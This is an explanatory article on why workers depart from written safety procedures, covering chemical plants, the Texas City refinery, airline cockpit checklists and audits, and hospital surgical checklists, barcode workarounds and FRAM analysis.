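The researchers then showed examples to supervisors, experienced operators and procedure writers, and asked why the departures occurred. In 2024 they observed and interviewed four more operators. They derived three categories of adaptation from the explanations. Routine adaptations are the way everyone does the job, such as using a tool that workers find more reliable than the specified one. Efficiency adaptations save time or effort, such as inspecting the next rail car while waiting for a bag to fill. Safety adaptations add protection beyond what the procedure requires. For example, one operator insisted on inspecting the bottom of a rail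 car before loading it, because dirt or old product in a broken hatch could contaminate the new load.

These categories give managers and workers a way to discuss departures without calling them all violations. They are much less useful for deciding which departures are safe, because the researchers sorted departures by how people explained them. If a worker said that a change saved time, it was an efficiency adaptation, which by definition maintains safety. No category covers departures that seem sensible but are dangerous. The overfilling at Texas City would probably have counted as routine, because everyone did it, or as a safety adaptation, because it protected the furnace.

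The completed tasks don't show that the work was safe either. If each of the 40 procedures counts as one run, a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, which would be far too high for loading hazardous chemicals. The 18 earlier start-ups at Texas City had also ended without disaster.

Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that not all adaptations improve safety, and call their framework a hypothesis that needs testing at other companies and on other tasks. They also note that workers may have behaved differently on camera. If so, the true share of departures was probably higher than a third.

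### What managers hear about

BP's managers were probably not unusual in knowing so little about their operators' habits. In *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who used procedures at a large chemical company and 13 administrators, including managers, engineers and safety staff. On average, the users estimated that they departed from procedures 30.8% of the time, while the administrators estimated 19.8%.

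The gap is in the direction one would expect, but the evidence for it is weak. Estimates in both groups ranged from 0% to 90%, with standard deviations of 33.5 and 24.5 points. If everyone answered, the standard error of the difference is

√(33.5²/26 + 24.5²/13) ≈ 9.5 points

An 11-point gap is only slightly larger than that and could easily be due to chance. The users' average is close to the 32.9% in the filmed study, but that may also be coincidence, because one figure is a share of time and the other a share of steps.

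Three of the administrators based their estimates on internal error reports, and those estimates averaged just 5%. Such reports are unlikely to include departures from procedure that work.

Interviews, in turn, can miss unintentional departures from procedures. Five administrators mentioned such departures, but no users did. People can't report slips they never noticed, like the anaesthetists who didn't realise they were over-ventilating their patients. Observation can catch those slips, but interviews are better at explaining deliberate changes, so a revalidation team needs both.

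Many of the users also said they followed the procedure more closely when a task was unfamiliar, and a few said the same of hazardous tasks. Managers should not count on this. The Texas City unit started up about four times a year, and operators still overfilled the tower in most of those start-ups, which are among the more dangerous things a refinery does.

### Tracing a departure to its effects

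*Performance Analysis Technique* (Ashraf, Jei and colleagues) proposes a way of judging departures from a procedure that does not depend on whether the task succeeded. The paper demonstrates it on a 16-step procedure for flushing a column attached to a vessel that separates gas, water and oil. The flush helps ensure that the vessel's level display is accurate. A worker wearing a camera carried out the procedure in a training simulator of an offshore oil platform.

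The analysts break the written procedure and the work recorded on video into steps and smaller actions. They then link each step to the goals it serves, at four levels. For example, closing a valve helps to isolate the column, which is one of the tasks involved in flushing it. Flushing contributes to the goals of the whole system, which are safe operation, good products and efficient separation. Wherever the worker departed from the written procedure, the analysts check whether the goals at every level are still met.

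The worker closed two isolation valves in the wrong order. The column was isolated either way, so the researchers judged this acceptable and suggested the company might rewrite the procedure to allow both orders. The worker also opened a vent valve quickly, although the procedure said to open it slowly. The gas came out and the flush succeeded, but the researchers judged the quick opening unacceptable because a sudden release of pressurised gas could have injured the worker or damaged equipment. They suggested training, clearer instructions or a device to stop the valve from opening quickly.

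The Performance Analysis Technique improves on audits of compliance or results alone by identifying the purpose of each step. An auditor who checked only compliance would have objected to both departures, while one who checked only results would have passed both.

The technique still relies on somebody knowing the hazards. The analysts could not learn from the diagram of goals that the gas was dangerous; they had to know that already. An analyst at Texas City who knew only what the operators knew would have linked a high tower level to protecting the furnace and finishing the start-up, and might well have approved it. The technique therefore needs someone who understands the design of the equipment as well as someone who does the work. The researchers have demonstrated it on only one task and list bias in the analyst's interpretation among its weaknesses.

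### Enforce the procedure or change it?

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes two models of how procedures produce safety. In the first, a procedure is the best and safest way to do a job, so organisations should teach people the procedures and make sure they follow them. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot cover every situation, so safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Under this model, organisations should find out why practice differs from the written procedure.

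In a 2013 review of research on safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys drew a similar contrast between two models. In the first, rules are fixed limits that managers impose, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local, changeable products of operators' expertise, and much of an operator's competence lies in adapting them to real conditions. Hale and Borys tried to combine the two models by making the monitoring and revision of rules central to rule management.

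Dekker argues that the first model leaves people in a double bind when something unexpected happens. If they stick to a procedure that no longer fits, they may cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility. If they adapt it without fully understanding the situation, they may also cause an accident and be blamed for disobedience.

His main example is a passenger jet that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After the crew noticed smoke, the co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The example does not prove that a faster descent would have saved the passengers and crew. The pilots had to choose without knowing how bad the fire was or how much time they had.

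Stricter enforcement does not remove this dilemma. It makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt, which should lead to fewer bad adaptations but more failures to adapt when they should. Giving people more freedom has the opposite effect. Dekker proposes making people better at judging when to adapt, although he admits it is unclear how to train this. One idea he mentions is for airlines to decide in advance which tasks pilots should drop first when overloaded.

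The case for strict compliance is stronger than this account may suggest. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that such studies look only at accidents, and that safe flights may involve just as many departures. His objection to the aircraft study is good, but it does not refute an international survey, cited by Mendoza and colleagues, which found that operators' departures from procedures correlated with their incidents and near misses. Bad procedures could still be causing both the departures and the incidents.

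A plant manager might reasonably find that evidence less persuasive than the practical arguments, several of which come from Texas City. Experience teaches operators about common problems, such as losing the flow to a furnace, but not about disasters that have not yet happened. A procedure can protect them from hazards that nobody on the shift has seen. It also helps people coordinate. The night operator at Texas City did not use the procedure while filling the equipment or record which steps he had completed, so the day shift had no reliable account of what remained to be done.

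Complying with a procedure can mean following it or, when it doesn't fit, stopping to get it changed. This works only if changes are quick enough that people bother to ask for them. Mendoza and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies contributed to further departures from procedures by changing them only after a major incident or near miss.

The double bind is also more serious when people can't stop. The pilots near Halifax were dealing with a fire and could not wait for somebody to revise the checklist. The operators at Texas City had more time, and the night shift had stopped the start-up for several hours. "Follow it or stop" seems the right default for hazardous work that can safely wait. When stopping is dangerous, people need room to adapt and some preparation to do so. Strictly enforcing the order in which someone inspects rail cars would often achieve little, once somebody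 has checked that the order doesn't matter.

### Telling a protective adaptation from a dangerous one

Before deciding whether to change the practice or the procedure, a revalidation team can ask the following questions about each adaptation.

- What was the written step supposed to prevent, and does the new way still prevent it? Closing the two isolation valves in either order still isolated the column. Filling the tower past the transmitter's range removed the operators' main protection against overfilling it.
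- Does the adaptation exchange one hazard for another? The overfilling reduced the risk to the furnace at the cost of a greater risk of overflow. Operators are likely to know about the hazard they are avoiding, but an engineer may have to identify the new one.
- Would people notice if it started to go wrong? At Texas City they could not see the true level, and the high-level alarm was on so often that it no longer indicated anything unusual.
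- Could they still stop or reverse it in time? A worker who inspects a rail car too early can usually inspect it again, whereas gas that has escaped through a vent valve is gone.
- Does anyone else rely on the step being done as written? An unrecorded change can be harmless to the person who makes it and still mislead the next shift.
- Would it be safe on a bad day, with a faulty instrument, a new operator or an interrupted task?

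An adaptation that does well on these questions probably belongs in the procedure, after the same hazard review as any other change. If it does badly, the team should find out what problem it solved before telling people to stop. BP would have needed to give its operators a reliable way to keep the furnace supplied while the tower was at 50%. Otherwise, the next crew would have had the same reason to overfill the tower.

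## Airline observers and faults in cockpit procedures

Unlike the operators at Texas City, who chose to depart from the written start-up procedure, airline pilots often have no choice, because a form they need has not arrived or a gate agent walks in while they are setting switches. Three researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center rode in airline cockpits to compare routine flights with the manuals.

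Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2001), in *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, described the first 20 flights observed, all on Boeing 737s of a single airline. Loukopoulos sat in the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, took notes by hand and timed key events with a stopwatch. By the time of *Concurrent Task Demands in the Cockpit* (2003), she had watched 60 flights, and the study covered two major US airlines. She followed one crew throughout a three-day trip of 11 flights. The team also sat in on the airlines' training, read their manuals and searched the incident reports that pilots send voluntarily to NASA.

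### A departure on paper and in the cockpit

Pilots prepare an aircraft in two passes. In the first, called a flow, each pilot works around the panels from memory, setting and checking switches in a fixed order. The crew then reads out a short checklist of the most critical items. At the first airline, the flow before departure had more than 50 items and the checklist had 13. With practice the flow becomes quick and nearly effortless, because finishing each item reminds the pilot of the next.

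Loukopoulos and colleagues found that the manuals and classroom training gave the misleading impression that pilots do one thing at a time, control when they do it and work without interruption.

In practice, almost every item in the flow depended on something outside the pilots' control, such as the weather or whether refuelling had finished. Critical paperwork often arrived only when the aircraft was ready to leave the gate. The pilots then had to enter the data into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, while taxiing, when they should have been looking out of the window. In a typical sequence that the researchers put together from their notes, a captain breaks off the flow to hear about a problem with a passenger, again to take the final passenger count and a third time to deal with a faulty seat.

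Some departures from the manual were the pilots' own idea. The 737's navigation units take 5 to 17 minutes to align, so most crews switched them on as soon as they boarded and dealt with the rest of that panel at the same time. This was earlier than the manual intended, but it seems sensible, and the airline could probably have written it into the procedure. Pilots also did parts of each other's flows, depending on who reached the aircraft first. That looks riskier, because the researchers could not tell how the two pilots kept track of who had done what.

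### How a delay becomes a forgotten step

A harmless delay in setting the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings to give more lift at low speed, can become dangerous. Pilots normally set them for take-off at the start of taxiing. On a slushy taxiway, the captain may wait until just before take-off so that the wheels don't throw freezing slush onto them. By then the usual prompt has gone and the crew is busy with other things, so they may forget to set the flaps.

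In one incident report, a crew put off setting the flaps because of snow. While waiting in line, the pilots were absorbed in discussing an earlier fault when the control tower unexpectedly told them they were next. They rushed through the last part of the checklist but left out the earlier part, which included the flaps.

The checklist is supposed to catch an omission like this, but here the same disruption upset both the task and the check. Suppose pilots forget the flaps on one flight in 1,000, and the checklist fails to catch one omission in 100. If the two failures are independent, a crew reaches the runway without flaps once in 100,000 flights. But if whatever made the pilots forget the flaps also makes them skip that part of the checklist half the time, it happens once in 2,000 flights, or 50 times as often. (These rates are invented.)

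A warning horn is the last defence against taking off without flaps. *The Perils of Multitasking*, a 2009 article by the three researchers, counts more than 50 reports of attempted take-offs without flaps over about a decade. In many of them, the horn saved the crew. In a 2005 report, the horn did not sound because a circuit breaker had popped, and the first officer noticed the flaps only after the aircraft had left the ground. A Spanair jet crashed at Madrid in 2008, killing 154 people. Preliminary findings suggested that the crew had not set the flaps and that the warning system had failed.

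The cockpit study can't show how often interruptions cause mistakes, because the researchers noted what seemed significant and did not try to count everything. Sixty flights are also too few to show rare events. An event that happens on one flight in 100 has a 55% chance of not occurring on any of the 60 (0.99^60), and attempts to take off without flaps are far rarer than that. The incident reports include these rare events, but pilots submit the reports voluntarily, so they don't give a rate either. The argument therefore depends on both sources. Observers saw crews put off tasks and deal with interruptions on ordinary flights, and the reports describe the same situations ending in a forgotten step.

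### What one airline changed

The 2003 paper recommends having pilots perform critical actions at a fixed point. For example, an airline could have pilots set the flaps at the end of the checklist that follows engine start, rather than at some point during taxiing. It could also tell crews not to ask for permission to taxi until all the paperwork is on board and in the flight management system.

Both changes have drawbacks. Waiting for paperwork at the gate delays flights, and a fixed point for setting the flaps does not help on a slushy day, when crews have good reason to depart from it. For those days, Loukopoulos and colleagues suggest an obvious reminder, such as an empty coffee cup over the throttles.

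One of the airlines in the study spent months reviewing all its normal cockpit procedures and revised them to reduce multitasking and cope better with disruptions. The researchers report that error rates then fell substantially, but their article does not give the rates, explain how the errors were counted or compare the airline with another. New procedures usually come with training and extra attention, which might themselves reduce errors for a while. The result is encouraging, but another airline could not use it to predict its own improvement.

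Revising one item can also be harder than it looks, because the person who knows why it comes where it does may work for a different company. The aircraft's manufacturer designs the original flows and checklists to suit the equipment, and the airline may later alter them to suit its operations. Before moving an item, an airline needs to find out why it was put there, and writing the reason down helps the next reviewer. Barshi later worked on NASA's guidance for people who develop cockpit procedures, *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (2016).

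### Turning observations into figures

A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) also puts an observer in the cockpit, but it produces figures that an airline can compare over time. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas at Austin began developing the method in 1994. Analysts had found that existing data contained too little information about whether crews followed standard procedures or how their surroundings affected them. Ma, Pedigo and colleagues (2011) later worked on extending LOSA to aircraft maintenance and ground handling.

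The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to run an audit in its circular *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), which it still lists as active. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* attributes the method's success to ten characteristics, the first of which is observation by peers.

Observers, many of them pilots at the airline, train together so that they record similar events in the same way. They then ride on ordinary scheduled flights if the crew agrees. They don't record names, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers see. An audit therefore differs from a line check, in which an examiner decides whether a pilot meets the standard.

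Observers use the same form for every flight. They record threats, which are difficulties from outside the crew, such as bad weather or a late change of runway. They also record errors, which are the crew's departures from procedures or from what the pilots intended. For each threat or error, they describe how the crew responded and what happened next.

Before anyone analyses the data, a round table of people who know the airline's procedures checks the entries against the manuals. If an observer marked a crew down for omitting an announcement the airline doesn't require, the round table deletes that error from the data. The airline then uses the results to choose a few targets for change, and can repeat the audit later to see whether the figures have improved.

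The round table makes the data more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the manual is right. An observer who applied the 737 manual strictly would have recorded an error whenever a crew switched on the navigation units early. If most crews make the same "error", the airline should examine the procedure before blaming the pilots.

In LOSA results that Loukopoulos and colleagues cite from Robert Helmreich's research group, 38% of threats and 23% of errors occurred before the aircraft left the ground. Relative to the number of threats, crews therefore made about half as many errors on the ground as in the air:

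(23/38) ÷ (77/62) ≈ 0.49

Crews may handle problems better when the aircraft is parked or moving slowly, or many of the threats there may be minor. Either way, ignoring the ground phase is unsafe, because a mistake made there may have no effect until take-off. The percentages also don't show how many errors a typical flight has, which an airline would need to know to judge whether it was improving.

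Airlines choose whether to run these audits. The FAA does not approve or monitor them, and airlines do not have to share the results. Pilots may find the promise of no punishment easier to believe when the regulator does not collect the forms, but nobody outside the airline has to check whether the observers were competent or whether managers acted on the findings.

### Do pilots behave differently when someone is watching?

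Pilots probably do behave differently when they are watched, at least to some extent. A pilot who usually skips a checklist item may well read it out when a stranger is sitting behind him, just as the chemical workers may have followed their procedures more closely on camera. An observer can also interfere with the crew's work, so Loukopoulos tried to stay silent and unobtrusive for most of each flight and saved her questions for the quiet part of the cruise or after landing.

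The objection is strongest for deliberate shortcuts. A shortcut that observers still see on many flights must be common, and the true figure is likely to be higher, but observers learn much less from never seeing one. A promise of no punishment gives pilots less reason to change their behavior when observed, but they may still want to look good in front of a colleague.

An observer's presence matters less for the interruptions in the NASA study. A gate agent with a passenger problem or a controller changing the runway is unlikely to behave differently because somebody is in the jump seat. Pilots may concentrate harder than usual, but they can't avoid forgetting things just by wanting to. Keeping up a performance also becomes difficult over a three-day trip.

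An airline could measure part of the effect of having an observer by using flight data recorders to compare speeds and flap settings on observed flights with those on similar flights without an observer. If the two sets looked alike, the airline could place more trust in the observers' other findings. However, the recorders would not show whether the pilots had read the checklist properly.

Asking for the crew's consent introduces a separate bias. Suppose one crew in ten refuses, and observers find that 20% of the others skip a particular check. The share among all crews could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the crews that refused skip it, to 28%, if they all do. An audit should therefore report how many crews refused.

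Whatever promises are made, the most dangerous errors are also unlikely to go uncorrected on an observed flight. An observer who notices that the flaps are not set for take-off will presumably speak up, since he or she is on the aircraft too.

### The checklist on flight 1549

Observers could have watched thousands of ordinary flights without seeing a crew use the checklist that mattered on US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board evacuated, five of them with serious injuries (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2010).

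According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity when the main engines can't. He then took over flying and asked the first officer to turn to the checklist for a loss of thrust in both engines. The first officer began the first of its three parts, but the crew did not have time to finish the checklist.

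The checklist assumed that the engines had failed at high altitude. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute takes 20 minutes to come down from 30,000 feet, but only two from 3,000 feet. The checklist's other preconditions were not met either.

| What the checklist needed | What the crew had |
|---|---|
| Time to work through three parts | A maximum altitude of about 3,060 feet |
| Enough speed to restart the engines, or enough height to gain it in a dive | Neither |
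| Engines that had gone out but could run again | Engines that were still burning fuel but had too much damage to recover |

The first officer spent about 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines. The NTSB found that this could not have worked because the engines had never stopped burning fuel. The pilots did not know that, and the NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine problems correctly. With better information, the pilots could have moved on to the checklist items that were still useful.

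The pilots were not at fault for choosing this checklist. The NTSB found that it was the most suitable one in their handbook, although it did not fully apply, and that using it followed the airline's procedures. The NTSB also concluded that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, but no checklist could have repaired the engines.

A simulator exercise like those at the Robinson nuclear plant could have exposed the problem, but only if the instructor had made the engines fail soon after take-off. The checklist was written for a failure at cruising height, so if the exercise had started there, the crew might well have finished every item.

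A reviewer could also have found the problem at a desk by listing what each part of the checklist required, such as a minimum height, a certain speed and an engine capable of restarting. The reviewer could then have asked what the crew should do if one of those was missing. Timing someone reading the items aloud and carrying them out at a mock-up of the controls would have shown roughly how much height the whole checklist needed.

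The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and then require airlines to use it. It also asked for tested guidelines on designing emergency checklists in general. These were to cover checklist length and include exits for crews who find themselves in the wrong checklist. For instance, a question near the top about the aircraft's height could send a crew at 3,000 feet to a shorter list. The NTSB also wanted the guidelines to consider the order of critical items, such as starting the auxiliary power unit, which the captain of flight 1549 had done before he asked for the checklist.

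## Hospital checklists recorded as complete but not carried out

The checklist on flight 1549 was clearly unfinished. An unfinished checklist can be harder to spot in a hospital, because the form may show it as complete when staff carried out only part of it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) developed its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008 as part of a campaign to reduce deaths from surgery. The team goes through it at three pauses, which Gul, Nazir and colleagues (2022) describe in *Surgical safety checklist compliance*. The sign-in comes before the anaesthetic, when staff check details such as the patient's identity and allergies. The time-out comes just before the first incision, when the team confirms that it has the right patient, operation and site. The sign-out comes after the surgeon closes the wound or before the patient leaves the theatre, and includes counting the instruments.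 Many hospitals have their own versions, so the number of items varies.

### How much a tick is worth

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to the individual items at one children's hospital. In most operations, staff checked only four of the 13 items, according to a blog summary titled *Paper* (2012). Written records can show much higher completion. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, a study based on records, found that 98.8% of 5,145 checklists were complete for all three pauses.

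Those figures come from different studies, so the difference between them does not measure how often staff ticked steps they had not done, and the staff who completed the 5,145 forms may have been unusually conscientious. But observers elsewhere have also found lower compliance than hospitals reported. Hospitals in Colorado described the checklist as standard practice. Trained staff watched 854 operations at ten of them for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) and found that compliance was suboptimal and differed between surgical specialties. Poon, Zuckerman and Mainthia (2013), in *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, used observers who acted like secret shoppers and found low compliance with some parts of the time-out.

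A tick is only informative if staff are less likely to make it when they have skipped the item. Suppose a team performs an item in 31% of operations, which is four out of 13. The team always ticks the item after performing it, but also ticks it 98% of the time after skipping it. (The 98% is invented.) An auditor would find ticks on

0.31 + 0.69 × 0.98 ≈ 98.6%

of the forms. The chance that the team really performed a ticked item would be 0.31/0.986, or 31.4%. Before looking at the form, the auditor would have put it at 31%. Reading another 10,000 forms would not help, because it would only give a more precise figure for how often people tick.

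Watching a few operations would be much more useful. If the team performs the item only 31% of the time, the chance of seeing it done in all of five randomly chosen operations is 0.31^5, or about 0.3%. This assumes people behave normally while someone is watching, which is more plausible if the hospital promises not to punish them, as airlines do in their safety audits. Salgado, Barber and Danic used audio recordings instead of observers. A recording should show whether anyone read out the patient's name, but not whether anyone looked at the wristband.

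Counting ticked boxes can also hide an improvement. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence to its checklist from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital adapted the checklist to its own needs with help from staff, and clarified what each item meant and how to run the pauses. If it had relied on forms that were already 98.6% complete, it could have seen a rise of at most 1.4 percentage points.

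Blank boxes on a checklist are more informative than ticks. Of the 5,145 checklists, 62 were incomplete, and the most common explanation was the absence of a team member, usually the surgeon. The time-out was missing from 31 of them and the sign-out from 27. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children’s Surgery*, a survey of American children's surgeons by Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, found a much bigger difference between the two pauses. About 84% of respondents said they always went through the checklist before the incision, but only 29% said the same of the debriefing after the operation.

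People may tick boxes to protect themselves rather than out of laziness. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* (Roland, 2018) quotes a clinician in general practice who complains that "people want every box ticked" because someone will audit the record. One of the clinician's examples is a patient with a sore throat who was found two days later to have an abscess. The complaint that followed cited the lack of any record of his oxygen level. Ticking the box therefore protects the clinician, whether or not the measurement would have helped the patient. A signature confirming that someone has read a procedure may be worth no more than a ticked box. A dispenser quoted in *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies* said staff often just read a procedure, sign it and don't look at it again until someone tells them to. Managers at Texas City also signed for their procedures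 every year.

### Two studies of the same checklist

If staff often skip the checks, a study of hospitals that have adopted the checklist may show little about the effect of carrying them out. This matters for interpreting two well-known studies with very different results.

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues studied about 8,000 operations at eight hospitals around the world, comparing patients before and after the hospitals introduced the WHO checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison for more than 100 hospitals in Ontario. The figures below come from Roybal and colleagues and from Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017).

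| | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% | 1% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. Both studies compared one period with another, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the results. The eight hospitals had also joined a trial of something new, which may have made staff more careful in general.

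One explanation for the Ontario result is that hospitals adopted the form without carrying out the checks. Almost all of them reported compliance above 90%, but these figures were self-reported. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when a team carries it out properly and has no effect otherwise. Ontario's 8.5% fall in deaths would then imply that teams carried it out properly in about 18% of operations (8.5/47). That is low but not absurd, given what Levy and colleagues found. The same calculation for complications gives about 3%, which is harder to believe. Poor execution could explain much of the difference between the studies, but probably not all of it. David Urbach also co-wrote *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), which is based on interviews with staff about what affected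 their use of the checklist.

Alternatively, the checklist may do less than the first study suggested. A checklist programme in Michigan did not reduce complications or deaths either. One surgeon in Roybal and colleagues' survey guessed that the checklist makes a difference in perhaps one case in 10,000. If each such case were a life saved, deaths would fall by 0.01 percentage points, too little for either study to detect. However, Roybal and colleagues conclude that most studies show better patient outcomes.

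The third explanation is that Ontario's hospitals were already safer, so they had less harm to prevent. This would explain a smaller absolute fall in deaths, but not a smaller relative one unless most of the remaining deaths were of a kind no checklist could prevent. If the checklist had prevented the same share of deaths as in the first study, Ontario's rate would have fallen from 0.71% to 0.38%.

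A study of this size would almost certainly have noticed. It covered over 100,000 operations. If half of them came before the checklist and half after, the standard error of the change in the death rate is roughly

√(0.0071 × 0.9929/50,000 + 0.0065 × 0.9935/50,000) ≈ 0.05 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval, ignoring the researchers' adjustments for differences between patients, then runs from a rise of about 0.04 points to a fall of about 0.16 points. The Ontario data are therefore incompatible with a halving of deaths, but they don't rule out a fall of about a fifth. The observed change, if real, would mean 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes' checking.

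The Ontario results are probably the better guide for a health ministry deciding whether to require the form, because they show what happened when many ordinary hospitals adopted it. They are less useful to a surgeon deciding whether to take the time-out seriously.

Researchers can try to separate the two questions by comparing patients whose checklists were complete with those whose checklists were not. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues collected data on 6,714 patients to study how compliance affected outcomes. But teams sometimes leave a checklist incomplete because the patient is unstable, which was the reason for 17 of the 62 incomplete checklists described above. Unstable patients are more likely to die anyway, so the comparison would make the checklist look more effective than it is.

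### Workarounds with barcode scanners

In some hospitals, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug package, and a computer compares them with the prescription. A scan is harder to fake than a tick, but it only proves that somebody scanned a barcode. Researchers have found patients' barcodes stuck to computer carts, for example.

In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues set out to measure how common such workarounds were in four Dutch hospitals and whether they were associated with errors. They defined a workaround as a departure from the ward's own protocol.

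Three pharmacy students served as observers. They studied the literature on observation, practised in a hospital outside the study and had to score at least eight out of ten in a written exam, with one resit allowed. Each then spent a week on supervised pilot observations, which the researchers discarded. On the wards, the observers pretended to be monitoring the drug distribution system so that the nurses would not change how they scanned. After each round, the researchers compared the observers' notes with the prescriptions and the ward's procedures. An observer who saw a potentially serious error was to step in, but the researchers still counted the error.

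Hiding the observer's real purpose makes nurses less likely to act differently while being watched. But staff who discover that purpose may be less willing to trust the next observer, a problem the airlines' method avoids.

The observers watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases, according to a later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*. This was nearly eight times the 8% the researchers had assumed when calculating how many observations they needed.

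Some of these workarounds may have been trivial, and the count depends on how strict the local rules were. For a prescription of two identical tablets, two of the hospitals told nurses to scan one and enter the number by hand, while another told them to scan every tablet. Scanning one tablet and typing "2" would therefore follow the procedure in the first two hospitals but count as a workaround in the other.

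Following the procedure could also produce a false record. One hospital told nurses that if a patient was asleep or away, they should leave the drugs at the bedside, record them as given and check at 2 am. An observer looking only for workarounds would have missed these false records.

### Why an association is not enough

The researchers planned the study to be large enough to detect a doubling of the error rate when nurses used a workaround. Such an association would not show that workarounds cause errors, because hectic rounds could cause both.

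In the invented example below, the error rate is 2% on quiet rounds and 10% on hectic ones, whether or not the nurse uses a workaround. But nurses use workarounds more often on hectic rounds.

| | Doses with a workaround | Errors | Doses without | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rounds | 400 | 8 | 600 | 12 |
| Hectic rounds | 850 | 85 | 150 | 15 |
| All rounds | 1,250 | 93 (7.4%) | 750 | 27 (3.6%) |

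Across all rounds, errors are twice as common when nurses use a workaround. A hospital that responded by forbidding workarounds would prevent no errors and would leave nurses even less time on hectic rounds.

Van der Veen and colleagues knew about this problem and planned to adjust for the hospital, the type of ward, the day and time, the kind of drug, how the patient took it and how many drugs each patient needed, as well as for differences between individual nurses and patients. That should remove much of the bias, but not the effect of something that varies from hour to hour, such as a nurse being called away mid-round, except to the extent that the time of day predicts it.

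The definitions of a workaround and an error may also overlap. A workaround was a departure from the protocol, and errors included giving a dose in a way that departed from hospital policy. Counting the same act as both would create an association between the two even if no patient was harmed.

A better test would be to remove a cause of workarounds on some randomly chosen wards and see whether errors fell. For example, the pharmacy could supply half tablets with their own barcodes, so that nurses no longer had to scan them as whole ones. If errors fell only on those wards, the hospital would have good evidence that the change helped, and it would already know how to extend it to the others.

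### Mapping what each activity needs

Counting skipped checks shows a hospital where to look, but not why people skip them. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is one way to find out why. Analysts divide the work into activities, called functions, and describe each one under six headings. The examples here concern infusing a drug slowly into a vein.

| Aspect | What it covers | Example |
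|---|---|---|
| Input | What the activity acts on or transforms | A decision to treat |
| Output | What it produces | A syringe with the right dilution |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | An accurate body weight |
| Resources | What it needs or uses | A pump |
| Time | When it must happen, and how quickly | An emergency that leaves only minutes |
| Control | What monitors or regulates it | A second person checking the dose |

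The analysts then draw a line between two activities wherever one produces something the other needs. For instance, weighing a patient produces the weight needed to calculate the dose. If somebody guesses the weight, the dose can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. "Resonance" refers to the way ordinary variations can combine. A vague order and a hurried dose check may each do no harm alone but cause harm together.

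Matthew McMillan used the method in *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, the study that found 43 functions behind a veterinary hospital's seven written tasks. Staff reported that it was often impractical to use the online dose calculator, print a sheet for each infusion or do a full double-check, especially at night, in emergencies or when the hospital was short of staff. These safeguards were therefore weakest when mistakes were probably most likely. But skipping them was not always more dangerous, because a sick animal may need the drug immediately.

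McMillan proposed separate tools for different settings, such as a single-sheet calculator for anaesthesia and emergencies. He also suggested building an automatic check into the calculator, so that staff working alone at night would not need to find a colleague. These suggestions seem better than another reminder to double-check, but nobody had yet tested whether they made infusions safer.

McMillan's evidence came from an anonymous survey that drew 45 responses from about 100 staff, and he did not watch anyone work. No one has validated the model. The analysis took about 40 hours, and McMillan found the diagram so messy that he thought the tables behind it were probably more useful. A team with less time could fill in the six headings for a few critical steps and skip the diagram.

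### What nine wards changed

A larger study, *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis* (Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026), used FRAM to get hospital teams to reconsider their own procedures. The researchers worked with nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals on medication reconciliation at discharge, which means compiling an accurate list of a patient's drugs and resolving any discrepancies before the patient goes home. They interviewed 63 nurses, physicians and pharmacy technicians, modelled both the protocols and the actual work, and presented the differences to the wards.

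Three wards made a change:

- One cardiology ward began consulting the pharmacy about complex discharges, because nurses did not always feel equipped to explain the drugs to patients.
- Another cardiology ward, where practice varied at weekends, established a single weekend procedure for the whole hospital.
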